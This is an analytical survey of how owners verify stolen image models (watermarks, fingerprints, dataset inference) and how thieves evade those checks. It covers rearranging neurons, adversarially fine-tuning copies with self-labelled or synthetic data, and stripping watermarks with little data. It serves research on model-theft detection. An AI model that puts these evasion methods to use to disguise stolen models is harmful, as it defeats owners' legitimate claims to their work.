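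Fingerprints can have the same weakness if they depend on a model's internal structure. DeepJudge, a system for detecting copied models, uses six measures of similarity, four of which compare the outputs of hidden neurons. Yan and colleagues found that none of these four could run on a rearranged copy without adjustments. After the researchers removed surplus neurons, the four measures still failed to detect copies with two kinds of dummy neurons, but did detect copies in which existing neurons had been split.

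### Recovering the evidence

Yan and colleagues considered a verifier who knows how the method works but does not have the original model. That verifier can merge neurons with proportional incoming weights and delete any that contribute nothing. The watermarks still remained unreadable, because the thief had also rescaled the weights and the verifier could not tell the original scale. An owner normally still has the original model, and can use it to restore the order and scale of the neurons and read the watermark again.

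Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, automated the repair. Their program, CANON, runs the suspect model on a set of test inputs and looks for neurons that are active on the same inputs with proportional outputs. It merges these neurons and adjusts every later layer that uses their output. CANON restored all nine watermarks in four types of image classifier without changing the models' accuracy, usually in well under a minute. It did not change the structure of a classifier that nobody had rearranged.

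All of these experiments used MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. Jiang and colleagues argue that the images matter little because the repair concerns a network's structure, which is reasonable but leaves larger tasks untested. They also say that CANON does not need the original model, which is true for simplifying a network, but their results for reading the watermark are much worse when the verifier has no original to match the neurons against. Without one, the verifier read between 33% and 61% of the bits correctly for eight of the nine schemes, while guessing would get about half right. This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' finding that the verifier needs the original model.

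### Why rearrangement cannot affect dataset inference

Dataset inference does not depend on where a model stores its parameters. Let f be the owner's model and g a rearranged copy, so that g(x) = f(x) for every input x. For an image x with label y and a random direction δ, Blind Walk records the smallest number of steps k for which

g(x + kδ) ≠ y

Since g and f give the same answer at every point, this number is the same for both models. If the verifier uses the same images and directions, the 30 distances for each image are the same, and so are the regressor's scores, the effect size and the p-value.

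The argument also covers MinGD, although MinGD needs access to the parameters. MinGD uses the gradients of the output with respect to the image, and two functions that agree at every point have the same gradients, even if the verifier has to compute them differently. In practice, adding numbers in a different order can cause tiny rounding errors, which might occasionally change the length of a walk by one step but could hardly affect an average over many images.

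The white-box version of *MOVE*, however, lacks this property. It uses gradients that describe how a model's error changes when its *parameters* change. The list of gradients has one entry per parameter, so adding neurons changes its length. The method is designed for a suspect with the same structure as the owner's model. If the structures differ, the verifier first has to transfer the suspect's behaviour to a model with the owner's structure.

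Further training can weaken the trace that behavioural tests such as dataset inference rely on, because it can move the boundary around the private images even if most of the parameters stay close to the owner's. Comparing parameters, which researchers also do to trace language models, might then still reveal where the model came from. Conversely, a rearranged copy gives the same dataset inference result as the original but may be unrecognisable to someone who reads its parameters in the usual order.

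An owner can use both kinds of evidence in turn, starting with Blind Walk while the suspect is only an online service. If a court later orders access to the files, the owner can use the original model to undo any rearrangement of the suspect's parameters, then compare the two sets. This comparison can show that the suspect derives from the owner's model in particular, while dataset inference cannot tell a copied model from one trained on stolen data.

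A thief could try to defeat both by retraining the copy and then rearranging it. That would make the repair harder, because the restored neurons would no longer exactly match the originals. Yan and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested only attacks that preserve the model's answers, so their results do not show how much of the parameter evidence would survive.

### Encoders, which have no decision boundary

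Many companies now offer encoders instead of finished classifiers. An encoder turns an image or a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which customers can use for their own tasks. Developers often train encoders by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. For example, an encoder may learn to give similar representations to two different crops of the same photograph. Without classes there is no decision boundary, so neither MinGD nor Blind Walk can measure a margin.

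Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, replaced the margin with a measure of how typical a representation is. Their test works as follows:

1. A trusted arbitrator divides the owner's private images into two parts and runs the suspect encoder on one of them.
2. The arbitrator fits a Gaussian mixture model to the resulting representations. This is a statistical model that describes a cloud of points as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clusters.
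3. The arbitrator runs the encoder on the other private images and on images it never trained on, and calculates how likely the mixture model considers each representation.
4. A t-test checks whether the private images have a higher average log-likelihood than the unseen ones.

If the encoder was trained on the private images, its representations of the two private parts should resemble each other more than they resemble those of unseen images. An encoder that never used the private images should show no such difference. The arbitrator also fits a new mixture model to each suspect, which avoids a weak point of the original test, where the verifier judges the suspect with a regressor trained on the owner's model.

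Dziedzic and colleagues tested encoders trained on three datasets. The thief in their experiments could only query the owner's encoder and trained imitations on its outputs, so only the results for the encoder itself apply to an exact copy. The effect sizes are on a different scale from those reported in 2021.

| Owner's private data | Owner's encoder, equivalent to an exact copy | Imitations trained on its answers | Independent encoders |
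|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.92 (p = 6 × 10⁻⁸²) | 3.04 to 5.09 (p from 0.04 to 9 × 10⁻⁷) | −0.37 and 0.98 (p = 0.37 and 0.30) |
| SVHN | 23.88 (p = 3 × 10⁻¹²⁵) | 3.74 to 13.36 (p from 0.01 to 6 × 10⁻⁴¹) | 0.52 and 0.56 (p = 0.62 and 0.48) |
| ImageNet | 7.09 (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁴) | 4.04 to 7.32 (p from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵) | 1.63 and 0.69 (p = 0.08 and 0.54) |

At the 5% significance level that Dziedzic and colleagues used, the test identified every stolen encoder in the table and flagged none of the independent ones. At the stricter 1% level, it would have missed two of the imitations of the CIFAR-10 encoder. The table includes only the imitations made with the most queries, and the test missed many of those made with fewer, such as an imitation of the ImageNet encoder trained on that encoder's outputs for 5,000 ImageNet pictures (p = 0.99). The exact copies would be easy to detect at either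 level, but Dziedzic and colleagues did not fine-tune a copied encoder, so their results have no counterpart to the second row of the 2021 results.

The researchers also tested simple disguises on the imitations. They shuffled the numbers in each representation, inserted zeros or applied a linear transformation, none of which makes the encoder much less useful to customers. The test's p-values stayed below 0.01. A direct comparison of outputs was far less robust. For one imitation of the CIFAR-10 encoder, shuffling reduced the cosine similarity between its representations and the owner's, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, from 0.504 to 0.002. The mixture model is robust to shuffling because the arbitrator fits it to the shuffled representations, which form the same clusters with their coordinates in a different order.

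The test also needs the private and unseen images to be of the same kind. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that the standard training and test sets of SVHN differ systematically, so they merged the two and divided the images again at random before training. The difference casts some doubt on the 2021 results for SVHN, which compared images from the original sets, although the independent model passed that test. Owners have to make this random division before they train the encoder, so an owner who did not set aside suitable images then cannot fully make up for it after a theft.

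Encoders may be harder to test than classifiers. Self-supervised training usually uses many altered versions of each image, which reduces overfitting and makes training images harder to distinguish from others. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore needed a lot of data. For ImageNet, they used 100,000 private images to fit the mixture model and another 100,000 for the comparison, whereas the 2021 tests on classifiers used ten private images at a time.

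Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, criticise dataset inference for having to process the entire training set. This is an overstatement, since the 200,000 images it uses are only about 16% of ImageNet's training set. Their own test needs 0.1% of the training images and only query access. It measures how similar an encoder's representations of different crops of the same image are, because encoders give more consistent representations to images they trained on. The verifier compares the result with that of a reference encoder trained without the data in question. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (2025) makes the same criticism and describes a test for encoders that learn from partly hidden images, using 3% of ImageNet's training data. Both methods make it more practical to test a suspect encoder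 through its public interface.

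## Evasion by adversarial training, and why the result stops short of exact copies

None of the thieves in Maini and colleagues' experiments trained a model specifically to change its prediction margins. Szyller and colleagues tested one who did, in a paper first released in 2022 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. This thief steals the owner's private training images, not the model, and trains a new model on them adversarially.

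In 2021, Maini and colleagues found that dataset inference could detect models built by thieves who had the owner's private training images. On CIFAR-10, Blind Walk gave an effect size of 1.400 when the thief trained a different type of network on the images, and 0.778 when the thief used them to distil the owner's model. The corresponding effect sizes on CIFAR-100 were 1.471 and 1.098. All four p-values were about 10⁻⁵ or lower.

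### The experiment

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small even after someone has altered each image in the most damaging way allowed:

minimise over θ the average of max loss(f(x + δ), y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

Here x is a training image, y is its label and δ is the alteration. Finding the worst δ exactly is usually too hard, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The program calculates which small change to each pixel would increase the error, makes that change, limits each pixel's total change to ε, and repeats. The model then trains on the altered image with its correct label.

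Szyller and colleagues set ε to 10/255, so no pixel value could change by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The thief's model had the same architecture and training settings as the owner's, apart from the adversarial training. The verifier used Blind Walk with ten private images. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 effect size (p-value) | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 effect size (p-value) |
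|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 0.92 | 1.59 (10⁻²¹) | 0.73 | 1.58 (10⁻³¹) |
| Thief's model, adversarially trained on the private images | 0.86 | 0.12 (0.15) | 0.60 | 0.11 (0.43) |
| Independent model, trained on the public images | 0.64 | −0.29 (0.46) | 0.51 | −0.37 (0.67) |

Adversarial training removed more than 90% of the effect on both datasets. Neither p-value is close to a usual significance level, so the test fails to flag a model trained only on the owner's private data.

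Adversarial training makes the stolen model less accurate. It misclassifies 14 of every 100 CIFAR-10 images instead of 8, and 40 of every 100 CIFAR-100 images instead of 27. That could make it hard to sell against the original, but it is still far more accurate than the independent model, which was trained on only 10,000 public images. Szyller and colleagues also cite newer forms of adversarial training that reduce accuracy less, and suggest that a thief could recover the lost accuracy by fine-tuning on additional data. They did not test whether the model would still evade detection afterwards, and ordinary fine-tuning might undo some of the change in the margins.

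The thief's models still had slightly positive effect sizes, which might have been significant with a sample larger than ten images. If the p-value of 0.15 came from a single test and the effect stayed the same, about 50 private images would lower it to 0.01. On CIFAR-100 the owner would need well over a thousand. Szyller and colleagues revealed up to 100 images when testing some other models, but they report no such test for this one. Even a significant result would be hard to interpret, because they found larger effects in some independent models.

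### Why wider margins hide the gap

Dataset inference relies on a difference between the margins of private and public images. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, and much of the added robustness carries over to similar images the model has not seen. Both groups therefore end up with wider margins.

The thief trained the model against changes of at most 10/255, or about 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the noise in Blind Walk averaged 0.12. The training still protects against this larger noise because random noise does much less damage than a change of the same size computed to fool the model. A model that withstands the worst change of 0.039 will therefore usually withstand a considerably larger random one.

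It is less obvious why the difference between the groups should disappear. One possible reason is that each walk is limited to 50 steps, which would hide the difference if most walks around both kinds of image reached that limit.

Another possible explanation is that the confidence regressor learned to recognise private images from distances measured on the owner's ordinary model. Suppose that on that model the label of a typical private image changes after 12 steps and that of a public one after 6, so the regressor learns to treat anything above 9 steps as private. On the thief's model, the corresponding numbers might be 30 and 24. The gap is still six steps, but the regressor now classes all the images as private, and their scores hardly differ. Adversarial training may also have narrowed the gap, or made the distances vary so much between images that the gap is hard to detect.

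### Longer walks do not help

If the step limit is the cause, an obvious remedy is to let the walks continue. Szyller and colleagues tried limits of 25, 100 and 200 steps in addition to the standard 50. The table shows the results for the thief's adversarially trained models.

| Maximum steps | Average noise added | CIFAR-10 effect size (p-value) | CIFAR-100 effect size (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
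| 25 | 0.10 | 0.09 (0.09) | 0.12 (0.39) |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 (0.15) | 0.11 (0.43) |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.10 (0.08) | 0.13 (0.50) |
| 200 | 0.38 | 0.14 (0.16) | 0.12 (0.47) |

The effect stays near 0.1 throughout, and the p-values follow no clear pattern, so the step limit is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. The rise in average noise from 0.12 to 0.33 is a little puzzling, however, because doubling the limit can at most double the average if the steps have constant size. Something else may have differed between these runs.

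An owner who lengthens the walks has to do so for every suspect, including honest ones. With 100 steps, the independent CIFAR-10 model's effect size rose from −0.29 to −0.19 and its p-value fell from 0.46 to 0.37, a small move toward a false positive. The CIFAR-100 model's effect size fell from −0.37 to −0.43. Neither model came close to a false positive, but the longer walks brought the owner no benefit.

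### The trace may still be there

Two other studies suggest that adversarial training hides the trace from this version of the test without erasing it.

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, examined whether dataset inference still works when owners train their own model adversarially to protect it against manipulated inputs. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 10/255, the test succeeded with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. It did equally well on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

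The owner in that study fits the regressor to an adversarially trained model, while the owner in the evasion experiment fits it to an ordinary one. This difference would explain the contrasting results if the regressor is at fault. The comparison is not exact, because Szyller and Asokan used a smaller network and warn that the test can flag independent models. Still, it suggests a remedy that Szyller and colleagues did not try, in which the owner adversarially trains a second model on the private data, fits another regressor to it and uses both regressors on every suspect.

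Adversarial training can even make a model's training images easier to identify as training images. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers from Madry and colleagues. The ordinary one classified 100% of its training images and 95% of its test images correctly. The adversarially trained one classified 99% and 87% correctly, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 5. Song and colleagues explain that adversarial training aims to make a model robust on all inputs but can enforce robustness only on the training set, which gives individual training images more influence on the model.

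All six tested methods of making models robust increased the risk from membership inference, defined as twice the amount by which an attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. On CIFAR-10, robust training multiplied this risk by up to 3.5.

If a suspect model behaved like Madry and colleagues' robust classifier, it would correctly classify about 99 of 100 private images but only 87 of 100 public ones. The owner could find this difference, which is more than three standard errors, with only one query per image. We don't know whether the thief's models in the evasion experiment had such a gap, because Szyller and colleagues report only the models' accuracy on test images.

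Szyller and colleagues say this line of research might strengthen dataset inference, but that a thief could try to evade the new measurements too. The result counts against the test as published, which uses Blind Walk and a single regressor. It doesn't show that the owner's data leaves no usable trace in an adversarially trained model.

### The argument about exact copies

All of these experiments concern models that someone trained from scratch. For a thief who takes the parameters instead, Szyller and colleagues offer a short argument in the discussion at the end of their paper. Such a thief, they write, "might lack the data" to fine-tune the copy with adversarial training, and so their findings do not apply. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

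1. The evasion works by adversarial training.
2. Adversarial training needs suitable data.
3. A thief who has only the model's parameters may lack such data.
4. The finding therefore does not carry over to exact copies.

Step 1 describes the experiment accurately, but it does not imply that adversarial training is the only way to evade the test. A thief who has the parameters can change the copy in other ways.

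Step 2 follows from the formula for adversarial training, which needs an image x and a label y for every alteration it computes. The word "suitable" does not specify how many images the thief needs or how closely they must resemble the owner's. The thief does not need labelled images, because the stolen copy can label them. The thief in Maini and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment labelled 500,000 images this way.

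Step 3 is a cautious claim about what thieves own. Some will have no useful images and others will have plenty.

The conclusion in step 4 is less cautious than step 3. If a thief *may* lack the data, it follows only that the evasion *may* be unavailable. Step 4 correctly describes the scope of the experiments, since Szyller and colleagues did not test a thief with an exact copy and leave that case to future work. But the first three steps do not show that such a thief could not evade the test, and elsewhere in the paper Szyller and colleagues say something close to the opposite.

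### The concession

Szyller and colleagues discuss the evasion for each of three kinds of thief. They state that it also works for a thief who extracts a model through queries. This thief already needs images to send as queries, and can train the imitation adversarially on those images and the model's answers. They give no measurements for this case.

They write that the approach is "not directly applicable" when the thief holds the model itself, but that a thief with enough data could distil the model and then proceed exactly as the extraction attacker would. They add that this data need not be the owner's.

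This makes the conclusion about exact copies conditional. This method of evasion requires suitable data, and a thief who has that data can use it if Szyller and colleagues are right about extraction. The copy being exact does not protect the owner, since its holder can do everything an extraction attacker can do with the same images. The holder can also see the full output, where a public interface might return only a label, and leaves the owner no record of the queries. The holder's only disadvantage is that they may have no images, because stealing a file doesn't require any, whereas extraction requires inputs of some kind.

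Unlike a copied file, a distilled model needs a full training run. Adversarial training makes that run require more computation because the program has to compute an alteration for each image before learning from it. The student will probably also be less accurate than the original, and recovering the accuracy takes more data, which this thief may be short of. But a student trained from scratch has its own parameters, so the thief also avoids detection by direct comparison with the owner's file.

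The discussion mentions that adversarially fine-tuning the copy itself would take fewer resources. The evidence for this method is even weaker, because the thief in the experiment did not start from the owner's parameters.

### Is data theft really the hardest case?

Szyller and colleagues describe theft of the dataset as the setting in which dataset inference is "hardest to evade", because the two models have the same architecture and learn from exactly the same images. If they are right, evasion should be easier for every other thief, and we would learn a good deal about exact copies from the experiment after all.

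The comparison with extraction is convincing. An imitation learns about the private images only through the owner's answers, and in 2021 imitations showed a weaker trace of the data than most models trained directly on it. But an exact copy has the full trace from the start. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with Blind Walk, the unmodified and fine-tuned copies both had larger effect sizes than either data thief's model. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned copy and the stronger of the data thieves' models had about the same effect size. These results do not suggest that copies are easier to disguise.

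If a thief adversarially fine-tunes a copy, the gap in margins between private and public images could vanish or partly survive. The training would widen the margins around the thief's own images but not specifically around the private ones, so the margins of the public images could catch up. In the experiment, the gap vanished even though every training step pushed the boundary away from the private images. However, fine-tuning is usually brief and takes small steps, and the copy starts with parameters that encode the private data. Part of the original gap might therefore survive, as it did when Maini and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a copy.

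### Untested is not the same as safe

That the findings "do not apply" to exact copies does not show that dataset inference is reliable in that case, though an owner may read it that way. Showing this would require giving capable thieves an exact copy and a realistic supply of data, and finding that they fail to evade the test. Szyller and colleagues did not attempt this, and Maini and colleagues tried only ordinary fine-tuning and data-free distillation.

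Research on related tests gives little reason to expect an untried attack to fail. *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined dataset auditing, its term for determining whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, which includes dataset inference. Earlier studies had mostly checked whether auditing survives routine operations such as fine-tuning, pruning or a change of architecture. *DATABench* tested nine representative methods against 17 evasion attacks. None was robust enough, and even simple attacks could do serious damage. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* also criticises earlier evaluations for relying on attacks that were too simple.

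The thief in *DATABench* also takes a dataset and trains a model on it, so the benchmark does not test exact copies either. It does show that good detection results often depend on the thief not trying hard to evade detection. The detection of copied models in 2021 is real evidence that the test catches a thief who makes little effort, but much weaker evidence that it catches one who knows how the test works.

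### Only black-box verification

Szyller and colleagues state a second limit. They used Blind Walk throughout and did not try MinGD, which requires the verifier to have access to the suspect model's parameters.

MinGD might do better against a thief who uses adversarial training. It looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's label, and adversarial training trains a model to resist such changes. If the thief trains on the private images, the model may resist these changes better around those images than around others. Song and colleagues found something similar in membership inference. Attacks on robust models were more accurate when they used the models' predictions on adversarial examples than when they used only predictions on unaltered images.

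This advantage may not extend to a stolen copy. A thief who has the parameters but not the private images would train on other images, so the private ones would get no extra protection for MinGD to detect. Any remaining gap would have to come from the owner's original training. Nobody has measured, with either method, how much of that gap survives adversarial fine-tuning.

An owner also gets access to the parameters only late in a dispute. Szyller and colleagues expect an owner to go to court only if the black-box test justifies the expense, so a thief who has defeated Blind Walk may never have to hand over the parameters.

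## Does the holder of an exact copy lack data?

Szyller and colleagues' argument about exact copies depends on the claims that adversarial fine-tuning needs suitable data and that a thief who took only the parameters may not have any. This framing leaves out several cases between having data and having none.

Adversarial fine-tuning requires a model's parameters and a set of labelled images. The thief already has the parameters and lacks only the images and labels. The table shows where the thief could get them if the stolen model classifies blood cells by type.

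| What the thief has | Images for training | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the parameters | Artificial images that the thief derives from the parameters | The stolen model's answers |
| Unrelated data | Photographs of animals and vehicles | The stolen model's answers, which mean little here |
| Unlabelled data of the right kind | Microscope images of blood cells that nobody has classified | The stolen model's answers |
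| A few labelled examples | 1,000 images of blood cells | A specialist's judgement |
| A full comparable dataset | Another hospital's archive | The archive's records |

### Why robustness takes more data than accuracy

A model needs far more examples to become robust than to become accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task similar to the one behind dataset inference. Each pixel contains random noise and a weak signal whose sign depends on the class. The classifier's weights are the average of y·x over the training examples, so each weight contains the signal and some leftover noise.

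This leftover noise rarely causes a natural image to be misclassified, because the errors in thousands of weights mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can make the errors add up by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that most favors the wrong class. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a signal of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier trained on a single example then misclassifies about one natural image in 17,000. If an attacker can change every pixel by 0.25, it misclassifies about half. Averaging over 25 examples reduces the leftover noise so much that the same attack almost never works.

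In the version of the task that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, one training example is enough for accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows with ε²√D, where ε is the largest change allowed per pixel and D is the number of pixels. They proved that no training method can do much better. They found a similar pattern in experiments with real photographs. An adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all altered CIFAR-10 training images, but only 47% of altered test images, compared with 87% of unaltered ones.

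A thief who wants to defeat Blind Walk may need less data than these results suggest. The results concern the worst possible alteration, whereas Blind Walk adds random noise. The thief also needs only a model for which the regressor gives private and public images similar scores, even if that model isn't robust by a developer's standards. But a copy could become quite robust and still have a measurable gap between the two groups, so robust accuracy, the share of altered images a model classifies correctly, is only a rough guide to whether the evasion would work.

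### Labels from the stolen model

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a model should not inherently need labels to learn to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. In their method, developers train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images they have, use it to label a larger unlabelled collection, and then train a robust model on both. Someone who has stolen an accurate classifier can skip the first step.

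The labels can even be quite inaccurate. In Schmidt and colleagues' task, a wrong label flips the sign of the signal, so each wrongly labelled example cancels a correctly labelled one. If a third of the labels are wrong, the average signal falls to a third of its strength but keeps its direction. About nine times as many images would make up for this, provided that the mistakes are unrelated to the noise. If 95% of the labels are correct, only about 1.2 times as many images are needed. Carmon and colleagues proved a more careful version of this result, in which the classifier that supplies the labels may be wrong up to a third of the time.

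Experiments with SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, confirm that the images matter more than the labels. Adding 531,000 images labeled by a model improved robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Replacing those labels with the true ones added at most one more point.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images. Their robust model correctly classified 62.5% of test images altered by up to 8/255, compared with 55.4% for a similar method without the extra photographs. A model given ordinary training on the same enlarged collection correctly classified 96.4% of unaltered images and none of the altered ones.

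The fine-tuning thief in the 2021 tests of dataset inference had these same 500,000 photographs, and so did not lack data for adversarial fine-tuning. But Carmon and colleagues' model also learned from the 50,000 labelled images, which the thief would not have, so their result doesn't show how robust the copy would have become.

The extra images should also be relevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues analysed a mixture in which only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples are relevant. In their theory, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. If half of the images are relevant, the thief needs twice as many relevant ones and so four times as many images in total. If a tenth are relevant, the thief needs a hundred times as many in total.

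### When the only images are unrelated

In *DataFreeShield*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether unrelated images could replace the original training data. They took classifiers for several kinds of medical image and adversarially trained each one on a different medical collection or on CIFAR-10, using the original classifier's outputs as labels. Most of the resulting models had little robustness, and the few that gained some still did much worse than models trained on the original data.

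They also tried artificial images derived from the classifier. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images, with the robust accuracy for changes of up to 8/255 in brackets. All the results are for one type of network, ResNet-18.

| Images the classifier identifies | Original accuracy | After adversarial training on CIFAR-10 photographs | After adversarial training on artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
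| Kidney cells | 67.6% | 22.0% (0.0%) | 32.1% (31.6%) |
| Blood cells | 95.5% | 9.1% (0.0%) | 59.9% (19.3%) |
| Colon tissue | 92.2% | 13.3% (0.0%) | 33.1% (25.4%) |
| Abdominal organs | 90.7% | 79.4% (36.5%) | 83.4% (42.6%) |

Three of the four classifiers became nearly useless when the thief used photographs of animals and vehicles. The exception was the organ classifier, whose images Lee and colleagues suggest may share features with CIFAR-10. In all four cases, the thief would have done better with no real images. Unrelated data is therefore not necessarily better than no data, because the parameters themselves contain information about the right kind of image.

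### Making images from the parameters

In *DAD++* (2023), Nayak, Khatri and colleagues described retraining as infeasible for someone who has a model but not its training data, and they developed a way to protect such a model without changing it. A year later, Lee and colleagues showed that adversarial training is possible without the original training data. They had legitimate users of published models in mind, but the holder of a stolen file is in the same position.

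The artificial images start as random noise. A program adjusts each image's pixels until the model confidently assigns the image to a chosen class and neighbouring pixels have similar values. Many networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and variance of the signals that the training images produced. The program compares these statistics with the signals that the artificial image produces. Because the statistics are stored in the model file, anyone who copies the file also gets a rough summary of the private data.

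Images made this way tend to resemble one another, but robust training needs variety. Lee and colleagues therefore vary the relative importance of the three requirements at random from batch to batch. They then use these images, with no real ones, for adversarial fine-tuning, in which the network starts from the original model's parameters and is trained to match the original's outputs on both unaltered and altered images.

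They generated 60,000 images for the larger of their CIFAR-10 networks, a WideResNet-28-10, which Maini and colleagues also used for the owner's model. At the speed they report, this takes about 22 hours on one consumer graphics card. The resulting network correctly classified 86.7% of unaltered test images and 43.7% of images altered by up to 4/255. The corresponding figures were 94.1% and 62.7% on SVHN, but only 61.4% and 16.4% on CIFAR-100. One of the comparison methods left the CIFAR-100 network at 82.0% accuracy without making it robust, so robustness probably lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points.

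These results show that adversarial fine-tuning does not always need data. A thief who has only the parameters can make some copies noticeably more robust with a moderate loss of accuracy. Most of the medical classifiers lost so much accuracy that the copy would lose much of its value. The CIFAR results also involve alterations of at most 4/255, less than half the 10/255 that Szyller and colleagues used to defeat dataset inference.

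We don't know whether such a copy would pass the test, partly because the artificial images reflect the private data. Lee and colleagues warn that someone might compare these images with others to find out what was in the training set. If the artificial images resemble the private ones closely enough, training on them could widen the margins around the private images in particular and so preserve the gap.

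Earlier research starts from a model that is already robust. *Out of Thin Air* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains a small student to copy a robust teacher without any real data. A second network, the generator, turns random numbers into images and learns to produce ones that the teacher classifies confidently but for which the student's output differs. The student then trains on altered versions of these images. A ResNet-18 student reached 66.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 32.1% on images altered by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.3% and 19.2% on CIFAR-100.

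Such students can be much more robust on some classes than on others. *FERD* (2025) addresses this by generating more images for the weaker classes. For one type of student, it improved robustness on the worst CIFAR-10 class by 6.4% against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

This research is weaker evidence about evasion than its results might suggest, because the thief would need to start with a robust model. When Lee and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' method to ordinary models, the large CIFAR-10 network fell to chance accuracy and the CIFAR-100 network gained no robustness. If the owner's model were already robust, the owner would fit the regressor to a robust model, and Szyller and Asokan found that dataset inference worked well in that situation.

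A thief who knows what the classes are can now also get images from a text-to-image model. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues use such a model to protect existing classifiers without any dataset. The model removes noise from each input before classification and generates a few reference images of the task. A thief with no dataset could generate images the same way, though this would presumably work better for everyday objects than for specialised subjects such as tissue samples.

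### What a little data achieves against watermarks

The studies that come closest to testing a realistic thief, who has the parameters and a little data, are about watermarks. They show how much accuracy a copy keeps when its holder changes it with limited data, but they do not measure the trace that dataset inference tests for.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *REFIT*, fine-tune the stolen model to remove its watermark. Earlier attempts had mostly failed, which Chen and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning steps too small to change the parameters much. Larger steps also make the model worse at its real task. They reduce this damage by slowing changes to the parameters that matter most for the task, or by adding unlabelled images that the stolen model labels.

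The table shows their results for a watermark that uses a visible pattern as its trigger. The thief has some share of the original labelled training images, plus 100,000 unlabelled photographs from a different collection, STL-10. For comparison, it also shows the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on the labelled images alone. The stolen models were 93.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% accurate on CIFAR-100.

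| Share of training images the thief has | CIFAR-10, stolen model after removal | CIFAR-10, new model | CIFAR-100, stolen model after removal | CIFAR-100, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.5% | – | 70.8% | – |
| 20% | 92.8% | 87.4% | 72.0% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 93.2% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 93.0% | 75.4% | 71.7% |

Even without any labelled images, the thief removed the watermark and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about three on CIFAR-100. The loss was larger for some combinations of watermark and images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.3% to 85.7% when the thief used photographs from a shrunken version of ImageNet and the watermark was based on adversarial examples.

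In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) went further by limiting the thief to 2,000 images. Their method reconstructs inputs from the model's parameters and batch normalisation statistics, much as *DataFreeShield* does. It tries to produce inputs that resemble the owner's secret watermark images, then trains the model to stop giving the answers the owner expects. They counted an attack as successful if the watermark fell below the level needed for verification and the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy.

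They tested ten watermarks on CIFAR-10 with three levels of data:

- With 1,000 labelled images from the original collection, or 2% of the training set, the method removed all ten.
- With 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, it removed nine.
- Without any data, it removed the five watermarks to which it applies, which all use a single target class. The models lost at most 5.5 percentage points of accuracy.

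One of these five places a small pattern on the image. In that case, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.1% with the labelled images, to 92.5% with the unlabelled ones and to 89.8% with none. More suitable data reduced the loss of accuracy, but the thief succeeded without it.

Dataset inference may be harder to defeat than a watermark. A watermark is a set of unusual answers that the model memorised separately from its real task. The method of Lu and colleagues relies on this separation to find the memorised inputs and unlearn them. Dataset inference detects a trace of the private data, which is spread over all the images that taught the model its task. A thief therefore has no equally distinct target, and removing the trace might reduce accuracy more. However, adversarial training affects the margins directly, so a thief can try to hide the trace without finding it first.

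### Would someone with enough data steal a model?

Researchers often defend the assumption that a thief has little data by arguing that anyone with enough data to clean a stolen model could train their own and avoid the risk of getting caught. Chen and colleagues give this reason for studying thieves with small datasets. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) give the same reason in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*. They removed watermarks with 20% of the training data, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3% on MNIST and 1.7% on CIFAR-10.

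The linear classifier from the theory of dataset inference shows why the argument is attractive. (This calculation is an original illustration, not a published result.) The classifier has two sets of weights: w₁ contains the signal, and w₂ contains the noise of the private examples. Deleting w₂ would give every input the same margin, m‖u‖², so the gap that dataset inference measures would disappear, and the classifier would be as accurate as before.

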